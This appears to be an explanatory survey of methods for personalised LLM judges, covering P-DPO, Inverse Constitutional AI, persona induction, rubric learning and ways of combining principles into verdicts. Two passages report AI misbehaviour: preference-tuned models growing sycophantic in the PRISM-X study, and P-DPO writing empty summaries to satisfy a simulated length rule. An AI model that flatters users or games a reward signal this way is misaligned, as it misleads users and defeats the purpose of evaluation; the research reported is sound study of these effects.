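*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) measured both effects with simulated students. Each student asked a tutor 24 questions. For every question, the system picked two of six teaching styles and the student chose between the resulting answers. The paper measured how far the displayed answers fell short of the best pair available.

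The method estimates how preferences are distributed among earlier students, then updates that estimate with each new student's choices. On three groups of 350 students, it reduced the shortfall by 23–26% compared with a version that learned about each student from scratch.

Borrowing only an average is riskier. A method that learned the average student's preferences beat learning from scratch in two of the groups but did worse in the third. Puech and colleagues suspect that it pulled students towards an average that didn't suit them. To guard against this, their own system borrows only while borrowing has predicted past students' choices better than learning from scratch. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, the shortfall without this safeguard was 13% larger than with no borrowing.

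### A learned vector in front of the request

A language model can also store a user's preferences as part of its input. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this with P-DPO, a personalised form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on people's choices without first building a separate reward model.

Before a language model processes a text, it converts each word or part of a word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. P-DPO places a few extra vectors (ten in the main experiments) in front of the request. They take up the position of words but don't correspond to any. For user u they are

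e_u = e₀ + o_u,

where e₀ is the same for everyone and o_u is the user's personal offset. Training adjusts both, along with the language model.

Take a comparison in which the user chose answer y⁺ and rejected y⁻. Let π(y | x, u) be the probability that the model writes y when it has u's vectors in front of the request x, and π_ref(y | x) the probability under the original model. The margin for this comparison is

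m_u = β log[π(y⁺ | x, u) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x, u) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)].

It is positive if training has raised the chosen answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected one's. The constant β controls how far the model may move from the original. Training then minimises the loss

−α log σ(m_u) − (1 − α) log σ(m₀).

The part with m_u uses Ana's own vectors. The part with m₀ uses the same comparison but replaces her vectors with e₀, as if a generic user had made the choice. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls the relative weight of the two parts, and Li and colleagues mostly used 0.5. Everyone's comparisons shape e₀, so it moves towards what most users choose, and Ana's offset only has to record how she differs.

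The σ in the loss is the Bradley-Terry model again, with β log[π(y | x, u) / π_ref(y | x)] as the reward. P-DPO is mainly for writing personalised answers, but a builder can use it as a judge by calculating this reward for two new answers and picking the answer with the higher reward.

Li and colleagues tested P-DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They replaced ten annotators' real verdicts with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Ordinary DPO, which learns one standard for everyone, ordered only 25% of pairs correctly for the three in the minority, while P-DPO ordered 94% correctly.

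The test was easy because each of the three simulated annotators followed a single rule without exception and supplied more than 2,000 comparisons. For annotators who weren't in the training data, the model had to fall back on e₀ and ordered about 55% of pairs correctly, the same as ordinary DPO. The generic part of the loss was still useful, because without it, accuracy for new annotators fluctuated wildly during training.

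P-DPO also wrote empty summaries for the three annotators who preferred shorter ones. The researchers consider this correct, since an empty summary beats every other under the simulated rule. A real person who picks the shorter of two answers still wants an answer, so a judge needs choices that show when an answer is too short.

Preference fine-tuning has also done well with real users, who preferred it to personalised prompting in the *PRISM-X* study by Kirk and colleagues.

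### Preferences Ana would not have written

Li and colleagues argue that users' choices reveal many preferences that they don't state. Ana, for instance, would struggle to write down how many extra words a safety warning is worth to her, but weights fitted to her choices express that trade-off.

Choices can also show how often a person has no preference. Among the ten annotators who did both of He and colleagues' tasks, those who often chose neutral in one also tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.73). Few people would think to mention this tendency in a description of their preferences.

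Some of what the judge learns may be unwelcome. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning on people's preferences made the models more sycophantic, and participants rewarded them for the sycophancy. If Ana is like those participants, a judge that learns from her choices will favour the flattery she asked not to receive.

A user would have no easy way to find out what a judge has learned from her choices. If the judge uses her past choices as examples, she can read them but can't see what the model infers from them. She would learn little from a list of component weights and nothing from the vectors in P-DPO. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name each of their components from the answers that scored highest and lowest on it, which produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". These resembled traits that the researchers had built into the simulated users. Real users' traits aren't known in advance, so the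 labels can't be checked in the same way. Weights estimated from short histories may also be too unstable to be worth reading, since Chen and colleagues found that they reproduce poorly.

Ana can therefore correct the judge only by making more choices. In the simple version where only length matters, she would have to take the shorter answer in each of the next four pairs to bring the estimate back to even, at 7 out of 14. Length would then have no effect on the judge's decisions, which still isn't what she asked for, and the change would affect bedtime stories as much as instructions for cleaning a kettle.

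## Extracting written principles from a user's choices

Ana could read and correct the extracted principles, but it is hard to tell whether they fit her choices and whether they apply to pairs the model hasn't seen.

### Compressing choices into a constitution

In Inverse Constitutional AI, Findeis and colleagues treat extraction as a compression problem. They look for the short list of principles that best allows a model judge to reconstruct the original choices:

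maximise over c: agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n.

Here c is the constitution, |c| is the number of principles in it, and n is a limit the builder sets. The original choices are p_o, and p_M(c) are the choices model M makes with c in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which p_o and p_M(c) match. If Ana's constitution contained only "select the longer answer" and the model applied it without error, agreement would be 70%.

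Without the limit on the number of principles, the model could write a separate one for every pair and reach high agreement without learning anything that helps predict the next choice. But a very low limit reduces agreement. On 30 artificial choices that followed three known rules, agreement was 52% with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Three principles were too few for three rules because the method sometimes wrote two principles for the same rule.

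The method has five steps.

1. **Generate.** A model sees one pair, with the chosen answer marked, and proposes several rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. Each begins "Select the response that". The model does this twice for every pair. The second prompt claims that the annotator was looking for bad answers and asks for rules that pick out a bad trait, because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds of rule.
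2. **Cluster.** An embedding model converts each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups rules with similar numbers, so that "is more polite" and "uses polite language" should end up together.
3. **Keep one per cluster.** The program picks a rule from each cluster at random and drops the rest.
4. **Test.** A model applies each remaining rule to every pair and answers A, B or "None" if the rule isn't relevant. The program compares these answers with the person's choices.
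5. **Filter.** The program discards rules that don't help to reconstruct the choices and rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

The ranking favours broad principles over accurate ones. Findeis and colleagues tested a set of principles on 7,490 PRISM comparisons. "Select the response that provides a numbered list format" was right in 72% of the pairs where it applied, but it applied to only 18% of all pairs. A principle that favours overly long answers was right in just 58% of the pairs where it applied, but it applied to 97% of all pairs. Per 100 pairs, the list principle gives about 8 more correct answers than incorrect ones and the length principle gives about 15, so the length principle ranks higher.

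### Results on reversed choices and on two individuals

The main test on real choices used AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people judged each of 648 pairs. Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions from 65 majority verdicts and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 68% of the test verdicts with an extracted constitution and 73% without one. The constitution could add little because GPT-4o's default judgments already matched most people's preferences.

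The researchers then reversed every verdict. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed verdicts without a constitution and 66% with one extracted from reversed examples. When the researchers replaced the testing and filtering steps with a random selection of principles, agreement fell to 41%.

Written principles can evidently push a judge towards preferences it would normally reject. But a total reversal is unusually easy to describe, and a program that reversed GPT-4o's default verdicts scored 72%. A real user probably agrees with most people on most pairs and differs on a few, so a personal judge has to detect a much smaller difference.

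Findeis and colleagues also tried the method on two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The two users had made 12 and 9 choices, and each constitution had three principles. The table shows the average agreement over six runs, with the equivalent number of choices in brackets.

| Constitution in the judge's prompt | User A's 12 choices | User B's 9 choices |
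|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% (10.0) | 88.9% (8.0) |
| Extracted from User A | 93.1% (11.2) | 79.6% (7.2) |
| Extracted from User B | 83.3% (10.0) | 94.4% (8.5) |

Each user's own constitution worked best for that user, as a personal judge requires, but the gain was about one choice for User A and half a choice for User B. The researchers had too few choices to hold any back, so they tested the constitutions on the same choices that had produced them. They consider this acceptable for explaining a dataset, but it provides no evidence about the users' next choices.

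The principles vary in how widely they could apply. All three constitutions published for User B favour answers that avoid "abrupt or incomplete endings", which sounds like a lasting preference. By contrast, one of User A's principles favours answers that give context about the word "plagiarism", and another favours an accurate timeline of the Beatles. Neither would help User A's judge with unrelated questions. The researchers had asked for specific rules in this case to bring out differences between users.

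### Principles tied to a single prompt

The method can produce overly specific principles even when nobody asks for them. Henneking and Beger (2025) ran it in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* and obtained the principle "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce), which may explain one choice perfectly but is useless for nearly all others.

They trace the problem to the first step, where the model writes each principle after seeing a single pair. The later steps select from these principles but don't rewrite them. The random choice in the third step can make the problem worse. If a cluster contains "engages with the user's interests" and the version about hot sauce, the program may keep only the hot sauce version.

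The 10% threshold in the last step is meant to remove such principles. It would do so on a dataset of 1,000 pairs, where a principle has to be relevant to at least 100 of them. But with Ana's ten choices, a principle has to be relevant to only one pair, so a principle about vinegar that applied only to the kettle question and matched her choice there would pass with a score of +1. A builder who has only ten choices should require a principle to apply to several different requests, even though few principles may pass.

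Henneking and Beger tried two revisions. In the first, they asked the model for more general principles and kept the one closest to the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. In the second, they also showed the model three pairs of answers at a time, grouped because the chosen and rejected answers differed in similar ways in content, style and sentiment. The three conversations are otherwise unrelated, so a principle about a single topic, such as hot sauce, is unlikely to explain all of them.

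Researchers measured how many unseen choices a model could reconstruct from the extracted principles. As a control, they also gave the model irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs.

| Test data | Original method | First revision | Second revision | Irrelevant principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 artificial pairs, written to follow five known principles | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 62.5% |
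| 500 pairs whose ratings differed by at least 2 points out of 5 | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| 500 ordinary pairs about harmlessness | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

The revisions helped most where one answer was clearly better. They made no practical difference on the ordinary pairs, because better wording can't recover a preference that the pairs barely show. On those pairs, all three versions were only about 4 percentage points ahead of the irrelevant principles.

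Ratings may help more. When Henneking and Beger added the scores of both answers to the first revision's generation prompt, accuracy on the second dataset rose from 73.8% to 76.8%. If the prompt includes Ana's scores of 80 and 75 for two answers, the model has less reason to invent a sweeping principle than if it includes only which answer she preferred. PRISM contains such ratings, so a builder could use them for individual users too.

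### From reasons to a persona

A user's choices can be turned into a written description of the user as well as a list of rules. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) have a model write a short description, which they call a persona. The judge receives the persona along with some of the user's past choices.

The method divides the user's known choices into a training part and a smaller validation part.

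1. The model sees a request and two answers from the training part, without any information about the user. It reasons about which answer the user might prefer and makes a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the program discards the reasoning. It repeats this procedure ten times on random subsets of the choices and keeps the set of reasons that leads to the best predictions on the validation part.
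2. The model reads the surviving reasons, together with the choices they explain, and writes the persona.
3. The model repeats the first step with the persona in its prompt. The program again compares ten sets of explained choices and keeps the set that predicts the validation part best. These become the examples in the judge's prompt.

Ryan and colleagues also used a program to improve the instructions for writing personas. The program rewrote the instructions and selected sample personas using data from PRISM users. The resulting instructions also worked on Chatbot Arena.

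This method tests principles less directly than Inverse Constitutional AI does. It checks only whether a whole set of reasons or examples makes the judge more accurate. It doesn't apply a single sentence, such as "Ana values practical detail," to each pair and count the errors, so an incorrect sentence can remain in a set that improves accuracy overall.

The first step may also remove the choices that are most informative about the user. A model with no information about Ana will tend to predict what most people would choose, so the program tends to keep its reasoning when Ana agrees with most people and discard it when she doesn't. Repeating the step gives her unusual choices more chances to be kept, because the model may guess differently next time, but the persona could still describe a typical user more than it describes Ana.

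Small validation sets are another weakness. Suppose the builder uses seven of Ana's choices for training and three for validation. A judge that guesses at random predicts all three correctly one time in eight. If the builder tests ten worthless sets of reasons, and each leads to independent random guesses, the probability that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. The winning set might therefore have nothing to do with Ana's tastes.

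The researchers evaluated the method on 131 Chatbot Arena users, with a median of 7 pairs each, and 723 PRISM users, with a median of 22. They kept users with at least five pairs, requests where tastes could plausibly differ, and pairs on which several model judges disagreed. The baselines included a judge given no information about the user, one given demographic details, one given a running list of facts learned from earlier conversations, and trained models that represent each user as numbers.

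With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the full method raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 57% to 62%, although a baseline trained on everyone's choices reached 71%. Most of the gain seems to come from the examples. The judge also scored 62% with the examples alone, but only 54% with the persona alone, slightly below its score with no information. A persona alone did help the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, raising its accuracy from 54% to as much as 59%. These figures all have margins of error of about 4 points, so it's unclear how much a written persona contributes.

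Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with what PRISM participants had written about the AI behaviour they wanted. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a persona and a statement were a strong match. Of the personas written by Llama 3.3 70B, 56% matched their own user's statement and 46–47% matched a randomly chosen user's. One would expect phrases like "values accurate and well-structured answers" to fit many users, so a match is weak evidence that a persona is right. A mismatch doesn't prove that a persona is wrong either, since people's choices may differ from their statements.

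### Training the model that writes the rubric

So far, the model that proposes the principles has not been trained for the task. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains this model to write rubrics that separate a user's own texts from imitations. The method, PARL, learns from product reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines that the user wrote, and doesn't use pairwise choices.

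The rubric writer reads a sample of the user's texts and lists criteria, each covering a single feature of style, structure or content. A second model then checks every criterion against every text in the sample. At the strictest setting, a criterion is kept only if all the texts meet it, which removes criteria that describe only a single product review.

Surviving this check isn't enough, because every text in the sample would also meet a criterion such as "is written in English". The training therefore adds a contrast. It takes another text y_T by the same user and a set of imitations y′, which language models wrote for the same task using methods for personalised writing. For a rubric R with m criteria, the score of a text is

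S(y; R) = [S(y; r₁) + … + S(y; r_m)] / m,

where S(y; r_j) is the probability, according to a model judge, that the text y meets criterion r_j. The training signal multiplies one factor for each imitation:

Γ(R) = ∏ σ(κ · (S(y_T; R) − S(y′; R))).

The function σ is the same sigmoid as in the Bradley-Terry model, and κ controls how sharply the signal changes with a difference in scores. As an illustration, suppose there are two imitations and κ = 10. If the user's text and both imitations score 1, each factor is 0.5 and Γ is 0.25. If the user's text scores 0.9 and both imitations score 0.6, each factor is 0.95 and Γ is 0.91. If one of those imitations scores 0.9 instead, Γ falls to 0.48, so a rubric gets a high reward only when every imitation scores well below the user's text.

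The writer produces several rubrics for the same user, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward also depends on how many valid criteria a rubric contains. Qiu and colleagues tested two versions, PARL-A, which multiplies Γ by the score of the user's own text, and PARL-B, which leaves that score out. A control, PARL-0, rewards the writer only for how well the user's own text meets the rubric.

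The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to write the rubrics. They compared it with the same model without this training and with a much larger model with 235 billion parameters. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of the users' own texts that met every criterion in their rubric. The second is the same percentage for imitations generated by the most successful of seven methods.

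| Rubric writer | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 / 93.0 | 89.2 / 89.9 | 80.4 / 81.6 |
| Untrained, 235 billion parameters | 79.4 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 83.6 | 76.5 / 78.7 |
| PARL-0 | 100 / 100 | 95.4 / 98.5 | 99.8 / 99.9 |
| PARL-A | 93.1 / 90.5 | 84.8 / 77.0 | 83.2 / 81.4 |
| PARL-B | 93.0 / 92.7 | 86.0 / 82.4 | 80.4 / 75.0 |

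Without the contrast, PARL-0's writer learns to produce criteria that almost any text meets. The untrained models are little better at telling users' writing from good imitations, and on headlines their rubrics score the imitations higher. PARL-A and PARL-B score the users' writing highest on all three tasks, but by only 0.3 to 7.8 percentage points.

The difference is much larger for texts generated without any information about the user. Only 27% of such Amazon reviews passed PARL-A's rubrics, compared with 93% of the users' own reviews. Training also made the method more reliable. The small untrained model produced a usable rubric for 49% of Amazon users, while PARL-A did so for 99%.

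These rubrics describe how someone writes, which may have little to do with what they like to read. Ana might write to her assistant in lower-case fragments of ten words. A rubric based on those messages would help a judge assess an email drafted in her name, but it would also lead the judge to penalise a clear explanation of limescale for not sounding like her.

A builder could adapt the training signal to choices by treating the answer Ana chose as the authentic text and the one she rejected as the imitation. Qiu and colleagues don't test this, and the strict consistency check would need to change because it suits habits that appear in everything a person writes. Ana chose the longer answer in only seven of ten pairs, so a rule that had to fit all her choices would leave out her preference for longer answers.

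### Finding differences before naming them

A model that reads a pair and explains the choice may notice only the kinds of difference people usually talk about. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead finds the differences statistically, then uses a language model to name them.

The researchers convert both answers in a pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild this difference using about four of its 32 features for each pair. For each feature, a language model writes a short description, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs where the feature is strongly active. Another model applies that description to up to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard it if the results don't correlate with the feature.

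Only then do they look at which answers people chose. For each feature z, they fit

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where ℓ is the difference in word count between the two answers. The constant α absorbs any general tendency to choose answer A. The weight β measures how strongly the feature goes with being chosen once length has been taken into account, and γ does the same for length.

This procedure separates measurable preferences, the differences between the answers in a dataset, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict people's choices. Before asking Ana for any verdicts, a builder can therefore find out that her pairs don't differ in flattery and add some that do.

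Across seven datasets, the features improved predictions over guessing by about two-thirds as much as a fine-tuned reward model did. They also captured distinctions that a broad principle such as "prefers neutral answers" would miss. PRISM participants tended to reject answers that asserted definite opinions, but also answers that refused to give an opinion on a controversial topic.

Movva and colleagues checked the features against 5,000 comparisons for which annotators had written down their reasons. A model judge found that 60% of the reasons matched at least one feature active in that pair, against 33% for randomly selected inactive features. The method had no access to the reasons, so this is good evidence that the features often capture something people notice. The other 40% may have gone unmatched because the written reasons were brief or because people described their own motives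 poorly.

Ana's ten choices are far too few to train a sparse autoencoder, so a builder would have to learn the features from many people's data and estimate only her weights, much as Shenfeld and colleagues do with shared components. Movva and colleagues report that individual weights improved predictions on one dataset with just a few examples per annotator. The builder can also restrict the weights to selected features, which a purely numerical method doesn't allow. Ana's judge could then learn whether she likes bullet points without learning which political views she likes to hear.

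*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compares several ways of finding such features in model judges' verdicts and reports that sparse autoencoders produce substantially more interpretable features than the other methods.

### Rival explanations of the same choices

A language model can write a convincing explanation for a choice that nobody made. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) show this in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, where models describe one user who would prefer the chosen answer in a pair and another who would prefer the rejected one.

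In one example, someone asks whether brownies would be suitable for a school cake drive. The chosen answer is a simple yes, and the model describes a user who values directness. The rejected answer adds that the brownies may need individual packaging, and for that answer the model describes a practical person who thinks about logistics.

To check the descriptions, the researchers gave GPT-4o a description and both answers and asked which answer that user would prefer. With descriptions written by Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91% of the time, and its success rate was only 6 percentage points lower for rejected answers than for chosen ones. A doctoral student who rated 80 descriptions found those based on rejected answers about as plausible as those based on chosen answers, but thought they would apply to fewer people.

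Balepur and colleagues use the descriptions to train assistants that can serve less common preferences. Their result also gives anyone building a judge a reason not to treat a fluent explanation as evidence. A model that says Ana chose an answer because she is practical could have explained the opposite choice almost as well. The only evidence for a principle is how often it agrees with Ana's other choices, and two principles can agree with them equally often.

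Suppose that Ana's ten pairs looked like this:

| Pairs | Where the examples were | Ana's choices | "Select the longer answer" | "Select the answer with examples" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | In the longer answer | Longer 6 times, shorter twice | 6 right, 2 wrong | 6 right, 2 wrong |
| 2 | In the shorter answer | Longer once, shorter once | 1 right, 1 wrong | 1 right, 1 wrong |
| Total | | Longer 7 times | 7 right, 3 wrong | 7 right, 3 wrong |

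Inverse Constitutional AI would give both principles a score of +4. If the builder allowed only one, the program's choice between them would be arbitrary.

The builder needs more pairs like the last two, where the principles make different predictions. Say Ana asks how to turn down an invitation politely. One answer describes what a good refusal contains in 150 words, with no example. The other gives two sample replies in 50 words. The length principle predicts that she will choose the first answer, and the examples principle predicts the second.

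A single choice won't settle which principle is correct, since each has been wrong three times in ten. Suppose one of the two is correct, both are equally likely at the start, and Ana follows the correct one 70% of the time. If she chooses the answer with the sample replies, the odds in favour of the examples principle become 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. After four such choices in a row, they would be about 30 to 1. Because Ana will sometimes depart from her own principle, it would take about nine of these comparisons on average for one principle to get four choices ahead.

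The assumption that one of them is correct could also be wrong. Ana may like both length and examples, and a pair that makes her choose between them only shows which matters more to her. To find out whether examples matter at all, the builder can show her two answers of 100 words, one with an example and one without. Two answers without examples, one of 50 words and one of 150, would test length.

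Both principles could also be by-products of a preference for something else. In another experiment, Findeis and colleagues collected 30 pairs in which people from one region had preferred Mistral-7b's answer to another model's. The extracted principles favoured concise answers and raised agreement from 58% to 77%. But Mistral-7b won every one of these pairs, so any principle that distinguished its answers from the others would have matched people's choices, whether or not people liked them for their brevity. If most of the longer answers Ana chose came from the same model, she might have been responding to its tone.

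Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that very different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, and that a constitution's good fit doesn't show that a person used its principles to choose. Their software displays a warning about this whenever it generates a constitution.

An extracted principle is therefore a hypothesis about Ana's choices, even when it looks like an instruction she could have written. If she writes "give me examples", she is saying what she wants and a builder can ask her what she meant, whereas the only support for a model's "select the answer with examples" is that it fits seven of her ten choices. The builder should store that count next to the principle, along with the rival principle that fits equally well, so that Ana doesn't mistake the sentence for her own when she edits it.

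## Turning a list of principles into a verdict

A user may endorse every principle on a list and still get no verdict from it, because two of the principles can favour different answers. Whatever settles the conflict usually isn't on the list.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* separates three roles. A discoverer model proposes principles. An annotator model reads a pair of answers and votes A, B or "not applicable" on each principle. An executor, which can be a model or a simple counting rule, turns the principles or the votes into one verdict. A user who writes the list replaces the discoverer, but the builder still has to choose an annotator and an executor.

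### One pair and three executors

Suppose another user, Ben, has approved three principles and then asks how to word the subject line of an email to his landlord. Answer A has 120 words and includes three sample subject lines. Answer B gives general advice in 40 words. Neither answer flatters him.

| Principle | Vote on this pair | Share of Ben's past choices it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the shorter answer | B | 0.60 (30 of 50) |
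| Prefer the answer that gives concrete examples | A | 0.66 (33 of 50) |
| No flattery | Not applicable | |

A majority vote ends in a 1–1 tie. The majority-vote program in *Open Problems* gives ties to answer A, so Ben's verdict would depend on which answer came first. A priority vote follows the applicable principle that has best predicted past choices, so it picks A. A model judge that reads the three principles and both answers could pick either, because its prompt doesn't rank examples above length.

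The priority vote here depends on a difference of three choices. If the two accuracies came from separate sets of choices, each set would need about 500 choices to clearly distinguish a gap of 0.06 from chance. The ranking also comes from Ben's choices, not his words, so a builder who uses it to settle conflicts within a written list lets revealed preferences decide which stated preference takes priority, perhaps without noticing.

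### Measuring principles and executors

Take a dataset of N pairs. Let yᵢ be the answer the person chose in pair i, and vᵢ the annotator's vote on principle P. Then

coverage(P) = (number of pairs where vᵢ is A or B) / N

accuracy(P) = (number of pairs where vᵢ = yᵢ) / (number of pairs where vᵢ is A or B).

For example, the numbered-list principle that Findeis and colleagues tested on PRISM had a coverage of 18% and an accuracy of 72%.

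Two more measures apply to executors. If ŷᵢ(E) is the verdict of executor E on pair i of n test pairs,

reconstruction accuracy(E) = (number of pairs where ŷᵢ(E) = yᵢ) / n

agreement(E, E′) = (number of pairs where ŷᵢ(E) = ŷᵢ(E′)) / n.

On held-out choices, reconstruction accuracy is the same as pairwise accuracy. Agreement between executors needs a separate measure because equally accurate executors can make different mistakes. If two executors each get 6 of 10 pairs right, they may agree on all 10 pairs or on as few as 2.

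### What changes when only the executor changes

*Open Problems* tested three datasets of choices, PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, with each of six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. For each of the 18 combinations, it extracted principles with Inverse Constitutional AI and had the annotator vote on them. A program then built a list of 30 principles, adding at each step the one that most improved a majority vote on the training choices. The test sets had 128 pairs for AlpacaEval and 400 each for PRISM and Chatbot Arena.

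The table shows the averages for these original principles and for a refined set, called ICAI+.

| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with model judge, original | Agreement with model judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
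| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

The margins of error are about 2–3 points for accuracy and 4–6 for agreement.

With the original principles, the model judge and the majority vote gave different verdicts on about 27 of every 100 pairs. The averages imply that the model judge matched the person's choice on about 15 of those and the majority vote on about 11, so the model judge was better overall.

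The model judge scored higher than a majority vote on the test choices, even though the program had picked the principles to suit a majority vote. On the training choices, the majority vote scored 69.5% and the model judge 66.4%, but on the test choices the vote's score fell almost nine points and the model judge's fell two. Many of the principles probably fitted the training choices by luck. A vote counts a bad principle whenever it applies, but a model judge can ignore it and rely on its own judgment of what makes a good answer.

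That flexibility is useful in a personal judge, but it means part of the judge's accuracy comes from the model's general taste and is wrongly attributed to the list. A model judge given Ben's principles might score well mainly because Ben often likes what most people like.

However, the comparison is flawed because the annotator's prompt, as printed, contains the two answers and the principles but not the user's request, which the model judge does see. An annotator can't tell whether a principle for "instructions" applies if it has to guess what the user asked. Some of the gap between the executors may therefore come from missing information rather than from how they combine the principles.

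The decision trees did badly because a tree needs many end points to reproduce a majority vote. A tree checks one principle at a time and follows a different branch for each vote. For a majority vote over d principles (with d odd), it needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points. With 29 principles, a tree can't be sure that A wins until it has seen 15 votes for A, which leaves at most 14 votes open. Each end point therefore covers at most 2¹⁴ of the 2²⁸ combinations of votes in which A wins, so the tree needs at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384, end points for A alone. A priority vote over the same principles needs only 59. Small trees therefore tend to learn priority rules, even if the person was adding up many weak considerations. A short "if this, then that" list for Ben would have the same limitation.

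### How ICAI+ refines the principles

ICAI+ leaves the executors alone and improves the principles before they reach the list.

1. The discoverer proposes candidates, and the annotator applies each one to a sample of up to 100 training choices.
2. The program drops a candidate early if it almost never applies (usually, if coverage is under 2% after 50 choices) or if its accuracy is below 55% once it has received more than four applicable votes. The researchers set slightly stricter limits for two of the six models.
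3. If a candidate's accuracy falls between 55% and 65%, the discoverer sees choices the principle got right and choices it got wrong. It then rewrites the principle with a condition or an exception, and the new version goes through the same tests.
4. The program stops when it has 50 principles.

On AlpacaEval, the original method produced "Select the response that includes more specific hashtags". ICAI+ produced principles such as favouring concrete details except when the user wants brevity or a simplified format. The exception spells out part of the judgement that a model judge would otherwise make implicitly, which may be why the majority vote caught up with the model judge. The model judge gained only one point, well within the margin of error.

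The early test would be risky with one person's data. A principle that is right 66% of the time has about a 22% chance of getting two or fewer of its first five votes right, in which case the program would discard it. Refinement also took about 2,000 model calls per run to find the principles, compared with about 100 for the original method.

These principles all came from datasets that pool many people's choices, and nobody in the study wrote a list for their own use. We can therefore only infer that a personal constitution would leave as much to the executor. Ben's list is far shorter than 30 principles, so fewer conflicts are possible, but each vote matters more and ties are more likely.

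### When principles overlap

Ben's list could also contain near-duplicates, such as "gives examples", "is concrete" and "avoids vague advice". A majority vote would then count one preference three times. In *Open Problems*, ranking principles by correct votes minus incorrect votes tended to select such near-duplicates, because principles that resemble a successful one also score well.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* puts a number on the loss. Assume that there are m criteria of equal weight, that each favours the better answer by μ on average with noise of variance σ², and that the errors of any two criteria have a correlation of ρ. The probability of a wrong verdict is then at most

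exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ])).

The effective number of criteria in this formula is m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Ten criteria with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

A poor rubric can make a model judge less accurate than having no rubric. On about 10,200 human choices from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o agreed with people 67.1% of the time without a rubric and 55.2% with rubrics that a model had written from the request alone. On JudgeBench, a harder set of pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, its accuracy fell from 55.6% to 42.9%.

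The researchers' own method splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers satisfy, removes overlapping criteria and gives less weight to correlated ones. This raised GPT-4o's score to 73.7% on the human choices and 73.3% on JudgeBench. But the method also drops criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and Ben may prefer the weak model's answers because they are short. The researchers warn that this filter can fail on preferences such as brevity and recommend switching it off for them.

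### When models read the same words differently

So far, only the way of combining votes has varied, but the votes themselves depend on the annotator. To measure this, *Open Problems* sampled ten principles from each of the six models and had every model apply all 60.

| | Agree on whether the principle applies | Agree on which answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models, original principles | 82.8% | 72.2% |
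| Two different models, ICAI+ principles | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| The same model, run again, original principles | 87.0% | 80.5% |

The right-hand column includes only cases where both runs found the principle applicable. A model changed about a fifth of its votes on a second run, even with its randomness set to zero. Changing the model added another eight points of disagreement, and refining the principles barely helped.

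Judges can be much more consistent when they assess one answer against one specific criterion. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini checked answers against expert-written criteria, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with *Open Problems*. Still, "does this answer contain an example?" leaves less room for doubt than "which answer follows this rule better?", especially when both answers follow the rule about equally well.

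Vague wording causes judges to disagree even when they assess one answer at a time. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into rules and asked five open models whether real assistant answers complied. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the cases. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of cases.

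The same researchers found that the models usually read rules broadly but read some narrowly. Ben's "no flattery", for example, could forbid only praise of Ben or his question, or it could also forbid reassuring him or agreeing too readily. When the researchers told all five models how to read the rules, disagreement on the five most contested rules generally fell, although the most helpful instruction varied by rule.

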